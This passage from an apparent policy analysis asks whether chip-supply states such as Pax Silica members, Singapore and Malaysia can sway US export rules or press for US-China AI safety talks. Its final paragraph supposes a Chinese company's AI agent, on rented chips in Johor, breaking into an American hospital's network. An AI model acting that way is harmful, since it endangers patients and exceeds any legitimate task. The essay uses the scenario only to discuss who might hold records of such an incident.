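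The case for such groupings is that Washington can overrule one supplier far more easily than several. The members make most of the world's advanced memory and many of the chemicals and machines that chipmaking requires, so a joint objection would be hard to ignore. A loose precedent came in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued four months earlier. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement came amid protests from American partners and allies as well as the industry. Chip companies also lobbied hard, so it is unclear how much the governments' protests contributed.

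The rule of November 2026 is a better test, and it supports the sceptics' view. Singapore and the Emirates belong to Pax Silica, but both now face licence requirements. The rule also restricts who can make advanced chips for designers outside certain countries. Taiwanese designers can qualify as "authorized", but designers from Israel, another member, cannot, according to Holland & Knight. Membership did not protect any of these three members, and the group is not known to have protested jointly. Singapore negotiated by itself. Pax Silica is only a year old, though, and its members can still submit a joint comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

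### Have suppliers pressed for AI safety talks?

No supplier state is known to have made the supply of chipmaking machines, memory, chips or data centre space conditional on AI talks between the United States and China. Several have worked for AI safety by hosting meetings, which they could have done without any role in the chip supply chain. South Korea held an international AI summit in Seoul a week after the Geneva talks of May 2024, the Netherlands organised the first summit on military AI in The Hague, and Singapore has brought researchers together.

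Supplier countries have good reason to be cautious. A government that threatened to withhold supplies would suffer at once, while every country would share the benefit of safer AI. Either of the two powers it threatened could also retaliate. Suppliers have instead used their influence to seek access for themselves, as with the Dutch exemption of 2024 and Singapore's talks on "trusted" users.

Countries with large data centres may be able to offer information, which would be more useful than a threat. If a Chinese company's AI agent, running on rented American chips in Johor, broke into an American hospital's network, the Malaysian operator might hold records that neither Washington nor Beijing had. Malaysia would then have the independent source of information that Fey and Ramsay think a mediator needs. But if the November rule works as intended, most of the Chinese developers will leave,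 and Malaysian operators will have few such records.
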